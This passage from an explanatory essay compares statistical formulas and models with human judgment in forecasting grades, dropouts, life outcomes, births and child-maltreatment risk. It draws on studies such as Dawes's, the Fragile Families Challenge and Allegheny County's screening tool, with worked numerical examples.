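- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it is high if the judge's average weights are sensible.
- *C* is the correlation between what the judge adds to his or her own usual weights and what the best weighted sum misses.

A model of the judge is perfectly consistent and uses no information beyond its formula, so its correlation with the outcome is *G* · *R*ₑ. Take a judge with *G* = 0.8, *R*ₛ = 0.7 and *R*ₑ = 0.6. If *C* is zero, the judge's correlation is 0.34 and the model's is 0.48. To match the model, the judge would need a *C* of about 0.25, which means the judge's departures from routine would have to contain a fair amount of real information about what the formula misses. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*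 (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research which found that *C* is typically zero or very small.

This is evidence against the idea that an experienced reader can sense when a score is wrong, since that ability would show up in *C*. It is less conclusive about broken legs, because they are too rare to change a correlation much and because most of these studies gave the judges only the facts that the model had.

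Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, built 10,000 models for each task with random weights, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. On average, these models predicted about as well as the models of the judges, and in the Oregon committee's case they did better. Dawes concluded that the judges' principles were no more valid than any others that got the directions right. He had earlier suspected that judges followed valid principles but applied them unreliably. He still thought experts were essential for deciding which facts to collect.

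Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies of such models, covering experts and novices in several fields, and found that the models generally predicted better than the people. They found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on the judges' expertise. In one of the studies, twenty teachers read paper profiles of 118 kindergarten children, with five facts on each, and predicted their end-of-year scores for reading comprehension and word knowledge. Models of the teachers were more accurate than the teachers by 0.04 on both tests, which is a small gain. A teacher who predicts a grade for a pupil she has taught all year has also seen the pupil's homework and effort, which a model of her use of five recorded facts would leave out.

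### Two applicants and three sets of weights

Equal weights can succeed because regression finds the best weights for the students in the sample, and in a small sample some of the apparent pattern is luck. Dawes's rule of thumb was that fitted weights need 15 or 20 students per fact before they do better than equal weights on new students. His own regression used weights from half of the Oregon sample, or about 18 students per fact.

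Adding facts together also has a mathematical advantage. Suppose *M* facts on a common scale have an average correlation *v* with the outcome and an average correlation *c* with one another. Their plain sum has a correlation of *Mv* / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*c*) with the outcome. Because *c* cannot exceed 1, the denominator cannot exceed *M*, so the sum always predicts at least as well as the average single fact. For example, three facts that each correlate 0.30 with later grades and 0.20 with one another have a combined correlation of 0.44 with those grades.

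Dawes asks how to compare an applicant who has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be nonsense, because the GRE score would swamp the grade average. If applicants average 650 on the GRE with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 50, and 3.5 on grades with a standard deviation of 0.2, then the first applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades. The second is 0.6 above on the test and 1 above on grades.

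Suppose also that a regression predicting one reader's past ratings gives the test a weight of 0.6 and grades 0.2, while a regression predicting how past students did gives the test 0.2 and grades 0.3.

| Weights | Anna | Ben | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's (0.6 and 0.2) | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56 | Anna |
| Past students' results (0.2 and 0.3) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.12 + 0.3 = 0.42 | Ben |
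| Equal (1 and 1) | 2 − 1 = 1.0 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | Ben |

The rows use different scales, so only the order within each row is meaningful. The reader is impressed by Anna's test score and ranks her first, while both formulas rank Ben first. The rankings would differ less across a whole pool of applicants. If test scores and grades are uncorrelated in that pool, scores based on the reader's weights correlate 0.89 with the equal-weight scores, and scores based on the regression's weights correlate 0.98 with them. The choice of weights can therefore decide who gets the last available place without making much difference to overall accuracy.

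The reader might still want to make an exception for Anna because of some talent that neither number measures. Dawes objected that every such exception pushes out somebody with a higher score, and that Ben might have had an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked for it. I think this argument is stronger against casual exceptions than against exceptions in general, because a committee could look for the same talent in every file and score it.

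### Grades and jobs

Kuncel and colleagues asked how much accuracy organisations lose when people combine information in their heads. They collected 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students, published or written up by 2008. In each, the person and the formula had to use the same information as far as possible, and the formula could never use more. They also lowered the correlations of fitted formulas to allow for chance in the fitting, and excluded formulas whose makers had first selected the facts that happened to predict well.

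People predicted less accurately than formulas in both academic and work settings, even when they knew the organisation and the job well. The most widely quoted result, that formulas improved prediction by more than 50%, is for job performance. It does not estimate how much better a formula predicts grades, although Neumann et al. (2021) cite it for the prediction of "human performance" in general. Grades and supervisors' ratings are very different outcomes, so there is no reason to expect the same gap. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for range restriction, so they expected their figures to understate how well both methods predict.

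### Interviews

More information could make people's forecasts worse if they combine it badly. Dana and colleagues tested this with 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student interviewed another for 20 minutes and then predicted that person's grade average for a particular semester. The researchers also gave the interviewers the person's previous grade average and told them it was the best statistical predictor at the university. Most of the interviewers then made a second prediction about a student they had not met, using only the background facts.

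Predictions made after an interview correlated 0.31 with actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. The previous grade average alone would have correlated 0.65 with them.

In one group, the interviewees secretly began answering at random halfway through the interview. They answered yes if the first letters of the last two words of the question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of the interviews broke down. Interviewers rated on a four-point scale how much they agreed that they had learned something valuable for their prediction. The average was 3.31 in this group, 3.00 among interviewers who asked the same kind of yes-or-no questions and got honest answers, and 3.12 among those who could ask anything. The differences in these ratings and in accuracy were small enough to be chance.

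Dana and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to dilution, in which irrelevant details weaken a person's use of good evidence. They attribute the confidence to "sensemaking", people's ability to build a coherent story from almost any answers. They give the example of a job candidate who thought she had arrived five minutes early, while the panel believed she was 25 minutes late and admired her composure.

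The evidence that interviews make predictions less accurate is weaker than the evidence that people trust interviews too much. The first experiment involved only seven semester averages, from five interviewees. In a second experiment, participants watched interviews instead of conducting them, and access to an interview made no detectable difference to accuracy, although the loss was still statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two experiments. Previous grades also predicted new grades much less well in the second experiment, so an interview could not dilute their value much. The correlation across its eight results was only about 0.37, as calculated from the grades that Dana and colleagues list. In a third experiment, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

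Dana and colleagues also note, in the interviewers' favour, that Meehl's answer to the broken-leg objection was to count an expert's hits and misses, which treats every mistake as equally bad. A college that badly wants to avoid disastrous admissions might accept several ordinary mistakes to catch one. Dana and colleagues doubt that interviewers can tell such cases from false alarms, but their experiments included no such cases.

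### Wisconsin's warning system

Schools need forecasts for a different purpose, which is to identify likely dropouts while there is still time to help them. By 2015 more than half of American public schools had an early warning system. Wisconsin's, the Dropout Early Warning System, ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income, race and school size. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that schools received a list of students with a colour beside each name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high.

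Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the system's forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) with what happened to them. The AUC was 0.80. About 97% of the green group graduated on time, 83% of the yellow group and just under 70% of the red group. The system sorted students by risk years in advance, but most of the students it marked red still graduated on time.

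The scores also underestimated everyone's chance of graduating on time, especially that of White students. Among students who had an 80% chance of graduating on time, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that worked up from the lowest score would therefore have reached White students before non-White students at the same real risk. Perdomo and colleagues found this error by comparing scores with graduation rates across whole groups. Even a counsellor who knew every student on her list could not have found it by looking at them individually.

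An accurate warning is useful only if somebody acts on it and the action helps. Ideally, the school would step in when a student was labelled red, and the student would graduate despite the warning. To see whether this happened, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below and just above the cut-off for a red label. The system added a small margin for error to each score and marked the student red if the result was below 0.785. The two groups were practically alike except for their label, so any sudden jump in graduation rates at the cut-off was probably due to the label.

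A red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. This estimate is based on 1,888 students near the cut-off and has a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6 points. For yellow instead of green, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The labels may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. The method cannot estimate the effect on students far below the cut-off, whose need was the greatest. A separate randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on suspensions or low grades.

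Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual forecasts. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores, and tested both on about 40,000 other students. For each model, they looked at the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk, or about 4,400 students. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group, so the full model identified roughly 300 more students who did not graduate on time.

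Whether those 300 matter depends on what the school can do for them. If tutoring adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate, giving it to either group produces about 220 extra graduates. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the simpler model would do just as well. This holds only if tutoring helps a group with a 61% graduation rate about as much as one with a 68% rate. They point out that the students chosen by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, and so might respond better to help. The students chosen by the other model could instead benefit more, for instance if the help is meant for a problem that only some students have.

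Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that forecasts for whole schools or districts also give officials more to act on, since smaller classes and better buildings help everyone in a school. Five schools out of more than 500 accounted for a tenth of all the state's dropouts. However, a school-level model misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test students had a less than 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not marked as high-risk by the school-level one. Their schools had fewer students at risk and probably more staff time for each, so a teacher's own attention could make up for what the model misses.

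Nobody has shown that Wisconsin's system identifies at-risk students better than schools' existing methods do. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) argues that judging the system requires knowing the size of any such improvement, and whether teacher training or better facilities would have raised graduation rates more. The Wisconsin evaluation did not record which students teachers would have picked without seeing the system's colour-coded risk labels. The state advised schools to attend to students marked red first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that it did not prescribe what to do for them and kept no systematic record of what schools did. If a counsellor passed over a student marked red, nobody could check afterwards whether that decision was right.

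## The Fragile Families Challenge and the limits of predicting life outcomes

A formula can predict more accurately than an expert and still predict poorly. In Dawes's Oregon study, even the best formula left more than three-quarters of the variation in students' ratings unexplained. The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest, tested how accurately anyone could predict what happens to children and their families, given plentiful data and a free choice of method. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

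The data came from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They also questioned the children and their teachers, visited homes, and tested vocabulary and reading. The contestants received 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families. About 73% of the entries were blank, in some cases because a family had missed an interview or a question did not apply.

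The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's grade average
- the child's "grit", or perseverance, as rated by the child
- the household's material hardship, such as going hungry or missing rent for lack of money
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off
- whether that caregiver had taken part in job training

The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and withheld the rest. The 160 teams that made valid submissions fitted their models to the released half and predicted the other half. The organisers used one eighth of the families to rank teams publicly during the contest and kept the outcomes of the remaining three eighths hidden until the end. This precaution mattered because some models fitted the released families almost perfectly but did little better than guessing the average for the hidden ones.

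### What an R² of 0.19 means for one child

The contest scored forecasts by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving everyone the average of the released cases:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes.

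Salganik and colleagues compared these results with a simple regression that used four predictors. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best submissions were only somewhat more accurate than this benchmark, and many submissions were less accurate.

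GPA was the average of a child's grades in four subjects, each scored from 1 (D or lower) to 4 (A). Guessing the average for every child gives a mean squared error of about 0.425, or a typical miss of 0.65 grade points (the square root). With an R² of 0.19, the mean squared error falls to 0.344 and the typical miss to 0.59. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2019) describes its winning predictions as at most 20% better than guessing the average. That is fair for squared error, but the typical miss in grade points shrinks by only about 10%.

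Suppose the best model predicts a 3.0, or a B average, for a child. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every child, the range that should contain the true average 95% of the time runs from about 1.85, just below a C, to straight As. About one child in eleven would have an average more than a full grade point from the prediction. Guessing the overall average for every child would give a range of about 1.28 points on either side, and the model, using thousands of variables, narrows this to about 1.15.

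A low R² is harder to interpret for a yes-or-no outcome. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, point out that researchers have little guidance on how to judge a gain in accuracy against the base rate. About 6% of the families in the contest had been evicted. A well-calibrated model that gave a tenth of families a 24% risk of eviction and everyone else a 4% risk would have an R² of only 0.06 and an AUC of about 0.66, yet the high-risk tenth would contain 40% of all the evictions. A charity with money to help a tenth of the families would find this model useful, but a court that treated the high-risk label as a prediction of eviction would be wrong about roughly three-quarters of those families.

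The teams used very different methods but made similar forecasts. For every outcome, even the two most divergent submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Averaging the submissions therefore helped little. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, especially children with unusually high or low grades and households that had an eviction or layoff. An agency that checked one model against another could easily find that both made the same wrong forecast about a family.

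### Forty families

To find out why the forecasts failed, some of the same researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They concentrated on children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted, and included some children whose grades it had predicted accurately for comparison. The main interviewer did not know the predicted or actual grades, so as not to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

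Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Call two children observationally identical if every recorded fact about them is the same. By Recht's argument, the best forecast for such children is their group's average. With *X* for the recorded facts, *Y* for the outcome and *f*(*X*) for the forecast, the division is:

average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = average variance of *Y* among identical children + average of (*f*(*X*) − true group average)²

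The first term on the right is irreducible error, and the second is learning error. Suppose four observationally identical children get grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Their grades average 3.0, with a variance of 0.625. If a model predicts 2.8 for all four, its mean squared error is 0.665. Better estimation could remove only the 0.04 of learning error.

Irreducible error in this sense is fixed only for a given set of facts and a given date of prediction. Collecting different facts or predicting later can reduce it, so it is not the same as pure chance. The interviews suggested three sources of it, which appear below with learning error.

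| Source of error | Example | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the data were collected | Bella's father died and her mother became depressed. Predicted 3.06, actual 1.50 | A later forecast |
| Facts that nobody recorded | A neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents took the family in. Predicted 3.04, actual 3.75 | More questions |
| Facts recorded too coarsely | Hennessey's mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out. Predicted 2.71, actual 1.25 | Finer questions |
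| Learning error | The model misjudges the average for children with the same record | More cases, better methods or expert knowledge |

Hennessey's case shows how a survey can include a relevant question but have answer options too coarse to record how troubled a relationship is. At age 9, when asked how close she felt to her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. Many children with less troubled relationships presumably chose it too.

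More questions would capture more of these details, which could lower irreducible error, but they would also raise learning error. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, a model that considered each variable and each pair of variables would have 500,500 quantities to estimate, and only 1,165 of the children in the released half had usable grades. More cases would reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

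The interviews cannot show how much each source contributes. Families explained the children's grades years afterwards, when a death or a quarrel may have seemed a more obvious cause than it was. Other children with records like Bella's may also have lost a parent and kept their grades up. The outcome was also somewhat unstable because it covered only the most recent grading period. A boy the researchers call Charles took online classes that term in the basement, where he often played video games, and reported a grade average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and he said he got As in later years. An average over several years would probably have been easier to predict.

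### Larger registers

Life outcomes may be more predictable than they were in the contest. A few thousand families may be too few for modern methods, and governments hold records on millions of people. Salganik and colleagues cautioned that predictability might differ with other outcomes, shorter gaps in time or other data, and said agencies should ideally test accuracy on the administrative records they use. Lundberg and colleagues expected better predictions over very short periods, such as a day, or where an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide to the next one. Earlier college grades seem to be a good guide to later ones, judging by the first interview experiment by Dana and colleagues.

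A Dutch contest has since tested the argument about sample size. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to use data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In one part of the contest, 41 teams used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data. In the other, 12 teams used government registers covering family, income, work, education and housing, with about 4 million people in the training data.

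The contest used the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted) and precision (the share of predicted births that happened) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The best register model had a recall of 64% and a precision of 55%, giving an F1 of 0.59. Among 1,000 people, about 150 had a child. The model would predict a birth for about 175 people, 96 of them correctly, and miss the other 54 people who had a child.

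The best survey model did better, with an F1 of 0.76. Part of the difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample, but after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model still scored 0.63. The survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children, and a model that used only those answers scored 0.64 before the adjustment. Few agencies can ask a question this useful. A defendant, for example, has a reason to say he intends to come to court even if he doesn't intend to.

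Training register models on more people improved their predictions, but there was little further gain beyond about 100,000 people. The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's. Adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available. The register data in the contest left out medical treatment and healthcare costs, which might also have improved predictions.

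Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a model could do if chance in reproduction were the only obstacle. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were known and fixed, and left conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. The highest achievable F1 for the register population was between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The gap between 0.59 and that maximum could come from missing facts and imperfect models, but also from chance events that the simulation left out, such as a separation or a lost job. The true maximum is therefore probably lower, although better medical knowledge might make some of the simulated chance events predictable.

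### Language models

Language models might also help by bringing knowledge from their earlier training to a small dataset. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote life events as text and tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model to make forecasts from them. They argue that conventional methods may lose accuracy by discarding the order of events. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that a similar format worked well for predicting house moves, including with fairly small language models.

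The Dutch contest compared such methods with older ones on the same hidden cases. A language model tuned on written-out life histories and a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57. An older method that combines many decision trees won with 0.59. The submissions date from 2024, so newer language models may do better. But the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the data.

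None of these results shows how well a person would have predicted the same outcomes. The Fragile Families contest compared models with other models, and the closest thing to human forecasts in the Dutch contest was people's statements about their own plans. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study of people born in Britain in 1958, did compare models with experts. It used essays, among other data, and concluded that language models predicted cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. However, its sample may not resemble today's pupils, and an expert's assessment of a child may not be meant to forecast that child's education. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a social worker or teacher could pick out the forecasts that will fail.

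### Judging a forecast after the event

Suppose an official had reviewed Bella's forecast when she was 9. If children with her record went on to average about 3.06, the forecast was as good as the record allowed, and the official would have had no reason to lower it, even though her actual grade was 1.50. An agency that treats each bad outcome as proof of a mistake will push its staff to expect the worst for every child with a similar record, although most of those children will do much better.

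People close to a case can sometimes use new information to remove error that a model working from old records cannot. An official who learned two years later of the father's death would have had good reason to revise the forecast, and Charles's mother could see that he was playing games when he should have been in class. The broken-leg problem still applies, because people must also judge how much the new fact matters.

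Finding a faulty model takes results from many cases, as it did in Wisconsin. If a model's forecasts are 0.2 grade points too high for some group of children and the typical miss is 0.59, it takes about 35 children for the average miss to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Rare yes-or-no outcomes require more cases. By the same standard, a reviewer would need results from about 250 families to notice that a group with a forecast eviction risk of 6% had an actual eviction rate of 9%.

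## Allegheny County: child-abuse hotline workers shown wrong risk scores

Researchers found the errors in Wisconsin's dropout scores by comparing the scores with thousands of graduation records. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had to judge a score while the caller waited for a decision, before anyone knew how the case would turn out. A software fault made some of the scores they saw wrong, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could check whether the workers followed them anyway.

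### The decision and the tool

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the law defines it. Most other reports allege neglect, and for these a hotline worker recommends whether to screen the report in, subject to a supervisor's review. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied 79,725 such reports from 2010 to 2019. The county screened in 44% of them, and in 5.4% a child went into foster care within three months. NCJA quotes Erin Dalton, who heads the county's human services department, as saying that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

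If the county screens a report in, an investigator from another office visits the home and has up to 60 days to decide what the family needs. The investigator and a supervisor may open a case, which can lead to monitoring, services or, often as a last resort, a court order removing the child.

Before August 2016, hotline workers relied on the call and on county records, such as those of earlier reports, foster care and arrests. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county gave workers little guidance on using the records and couldn't tell whether a worker had looked at them. Workers also never learned what happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve.

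The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced that month, reduces the records to a score from 1 to 20. The first version used two models, one to predict placement outside the home and the other to predict a further report. Each score covered 5% of cases, with 20 for the riskiest. Workers saw only the highest score that either model gave any child on the report.

Taking the maximum makes high scores more common in large families. If 15% of children have a placement score of 18 or more, and the scores of three siblings were unrelated, the chance that at least one scored that high would be 39%. Siblings share much of their family record, so the real figure is between 15% and 39%.

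A placement score of 18 or more for any child produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a worker could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval. Workers could look up everything that went into the score, and they also had information from the call that the score didn't include, such as what the caller had seen that day.

### How well people predict maltreatment

Most of the pooled evidence on predicting maltreatment comes from risk assessment instruments, and there is much less on workers who have no instrument. Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge (2017), in *Predicting child maltreatment*, combined 30 studies of 27 instruments, with a total sample of 87,329, and found an average AUC of 0.681. Actuarial instruments, which combine the answers by a formula, did better than clinical ones, which leave the overall rating to the worker's judgment. This fits the results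 from psychology, but a clinical instrument still gives the worker a list of things to consider, so its accuracy isn't a measure of how well an unaided worker predicts.

An AUC of 0.68 is modest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 children will be maltreated, and that the scores of those 50 and of the other 950 follow bell curves of equal spread. If an agency investigates the 200 children with the highest scores, it will find about 21 of the 50. About nine in ten of its investigations will concern children who would not have been maltreated.

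In a 2022 re-analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the scores that Allegheny County's tool would have given to reports made before its introduction. Without the tool, workers had screened in 65% of the reports that it would have flagged and 61% of the others, so their decisions had little relation to the placement model's scores. Once workers had the tool, they screened in 77% of flagged reports and 49% of the others. The earlier workers may have been poor at recognising high-risk families, or they may have paid more attention to the call than to the family's history.

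Rittenhouse and colleagues compared outcomes before and after the tool was introduced. Two of them, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool, so they have a stake in the results. The table restates their results per 1,000 neglect reports.

| Result | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child was removed within six months | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
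| Screened in, but no child was removed within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Screened in, but investigators substantiated no allegation | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Every figure fell, though only slightly in the first two rows. Other changes in the county could have contributed, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found that investigations with no removal or no substantiated allegation became more common among abuse reports, which the county investigated regardless of score. The comparison suggests that workers with the tool did somewhat better than workers without it, but it can't show whether they were right when they disagreed with the tool.

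### The fault

Some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned 0. The tool could therefore count no earlier reports for a family that had three and show the worker a score that was too low. Smaller errors arose because information about the adults changed during a case, for example when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each worker saw with a corrected score calculated afterwards. Most pairs of scores were equal or close, and about 10% differed by more than five points. The researchers left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports about families already under investigation, and reports without a score. This left 11,802 reports (which the county calls referrals), some of which involved several children.

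Workers sometimes departed from the score they saw. They screened in 66% of the referrals shown with a mandatory flag, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. For families who should have been flagged, the screen-in rate was about the same whatever score the worker saw, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low.

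Investigators' later decisions followed the same pattern. Among screened-in referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of the families whose risk had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that workers had used information from the call or the records and were more likely to override the tool when its score was badly wrong.

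There is much less evidence on mistaken flags than on scores that were too low. The 2022 re-analysis, which used a slightly different sample, included only 41 referrals with a mistaken flag. If the 57% is based on a similar number of cases, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 66%.

To tell whether the mistaken flags influenced anyone, we need to compare families who had one with similar families who had none, which the comparison of 57% with 66% doesn't do. In the re-analysis, the odds of a screen-in were about 2.4 times as high for overestimated referrals with a mistaken flag as for correctly scored ones without it. An effect of that size would raise a 35% chance of investigation to about 57%. The result (*p* = 0.02) missed the strict threshold for statistical significance that De-Arteaga and colleagues had set, but they took it as a hint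 of automation bias. Workers may therefore have been better at adding families the tool had missed than at dismissing families it had wrongly flagged, perhaps because dismissing a flag required a supervisor's approval.

### Wrong inputs and wrong forecasts

The Allegheny results look like evidence that hotline workers can tell when a risk score is wrong, though whether they can depends on what has gone wrong with the score.

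| What is wrong | Example | What the worker can check |
|---|---|---|
| An input | The tool counts no earlier reports, but there were three | The family's record |
| A fact is missing | The caller says that a violent partner moved in yesterday | The call, though she must judge how much the fact matters |
| The estimate for a whole group | A court removes children from 20% of families with an estimated risk of 10% | Nothing in a single case; the error shows only in results from many families |
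| Nothing, but the unlikely outcome occurs | A court removes a child from a family with a sound 5% estimate | Nothing, since there is no error to find |

The software fault gave the tool wrong inputs, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers still had access to the correct records throughout. A worker who read that a family had three earlier reports had good reason to doubt a score of 4. The tool didn't display its inputs, however, so workers had to sense that the score was too low for such a family.

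Workers may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. A worker who ignored the score and screened in most families with a long history of reports would still appear to be correcting the tool's errors, because families whose shown scores were too low tend to have long histories. Workers ignoring the scores can't fully explain the results, since decisions did change after the tool arrived, but many workers may have given the score little weight.

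The re-analysis also found that, among referrals with similar corrected scores and allegations, workers were more likely to screen in a family whose shown score had been too low. The odds were about 1.7 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance of investigation into about 63%. If workers had only been correcting for the fault, they should have treated these families like any others with the same corrected score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the fault did not affect families at random and that the underestimated families really were at higher risk. This makes sense, because a false zero changes nothing for a family whose true count is zero. The fault therefore mostly affected families with something on record, and the workers may have given that history more weight than the model did. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not test this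 explanation on earlier referrals.

The corrected score is also a questionable standard of accuracy, because the model can still be wrong about a child when it has the right inputs. When workers' decisions match the corrected score better than the shown one, this tells us only that they agreed with what the model would have produced from the true record. If both the model and the workers gave too much weight to old arrests, the workers would look accurate by this measure while making the same mistake as the model.

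Acceptance for services is better evidence, because the investigator has visited the home and, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, does not see the score. But agency staff still make this decision, and an investigator who knows about the three earlier reports may open a case partly because of them. Her agreement with the hotline worker would then partly reflect their reliance on the same file. The measure is also limited by selective labels, because it exists only for families the hotline screened in.

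Workers and supervisors screened out about a third of the referrals with a mandatory flag. Very few flags were mistaken, so most of these overrides were almost certainly of correctly calculated scores. To measure whether workers can recognise when such a score is a wrong forecast, researchers would need to compare what happened to these children with what happened to similar children whose flags the workers followed. The study of the fault did not make that comparison. *Better Together?*, a 2025 study of a randomised trial in Colorado, tested a similar tool more directly.

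De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that workers hired later might check the raw records less carefully than these workers, who had learned to read them before the tool existed. Showing workers the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have convinced them that they no longer needed to open the original records. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes earlier research in which hotline workers were told very little about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable and made a game of working out what changed the score. A worker who doesn't know what a score includes can easily count the same fact twice, for example by raising her estimate because of an old arrest that the model has already counted, which makes a sound score worse.

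Workers might learn something from the tool even when its score is wrong. In the 2020 study, the share of families screened in, among those who would have qualified for a flag, rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, which is surprising because the fault often kept the flag from appearing. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations: the scores shown for most of these families were still fairly high, and using the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history. If the second explanation is right, some of the workers' skill at resisting wrong scores came from using the tool.

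### Overrides and race

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. After their paper went to press, the county sent them a corrected dataset, and they repeated the calculations. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give the new figures for the share of children screened in:

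| Who or what decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers using the tool had a much smaller racial gap than the tool would have had alone. Part of the difference could arise because the tool alone would have screened in more children overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues re-analysed the data with the tool screening in the same share of referrals as the workers did. The tool's gap was then 15 points (66% against 51%) and the workers' was 9, the same as before they had the tool.

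De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently for Black children, which suggests that workers were not recognising and overriding racially biased scores. The racial gap was smaller because workers also considered other things. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by one of the same researchers, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and thought that a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on the present. Disregarding an old prison term may be fair, but whether it predicts harm to a child is an empirical question that one worker's experience cannot reliably answer.

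A smaller gap doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate either. Cheng and colleagues originally found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. The corrected data reversed the result, with 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues now say that no clear conclusion about accuracy is possible. They add that it is unfair to judge workers by events they aren't trying to predict. For example, a worker who orders an investigation because a toddler may be alone in a flat that evening isn't forecasting foster care over the next two years.

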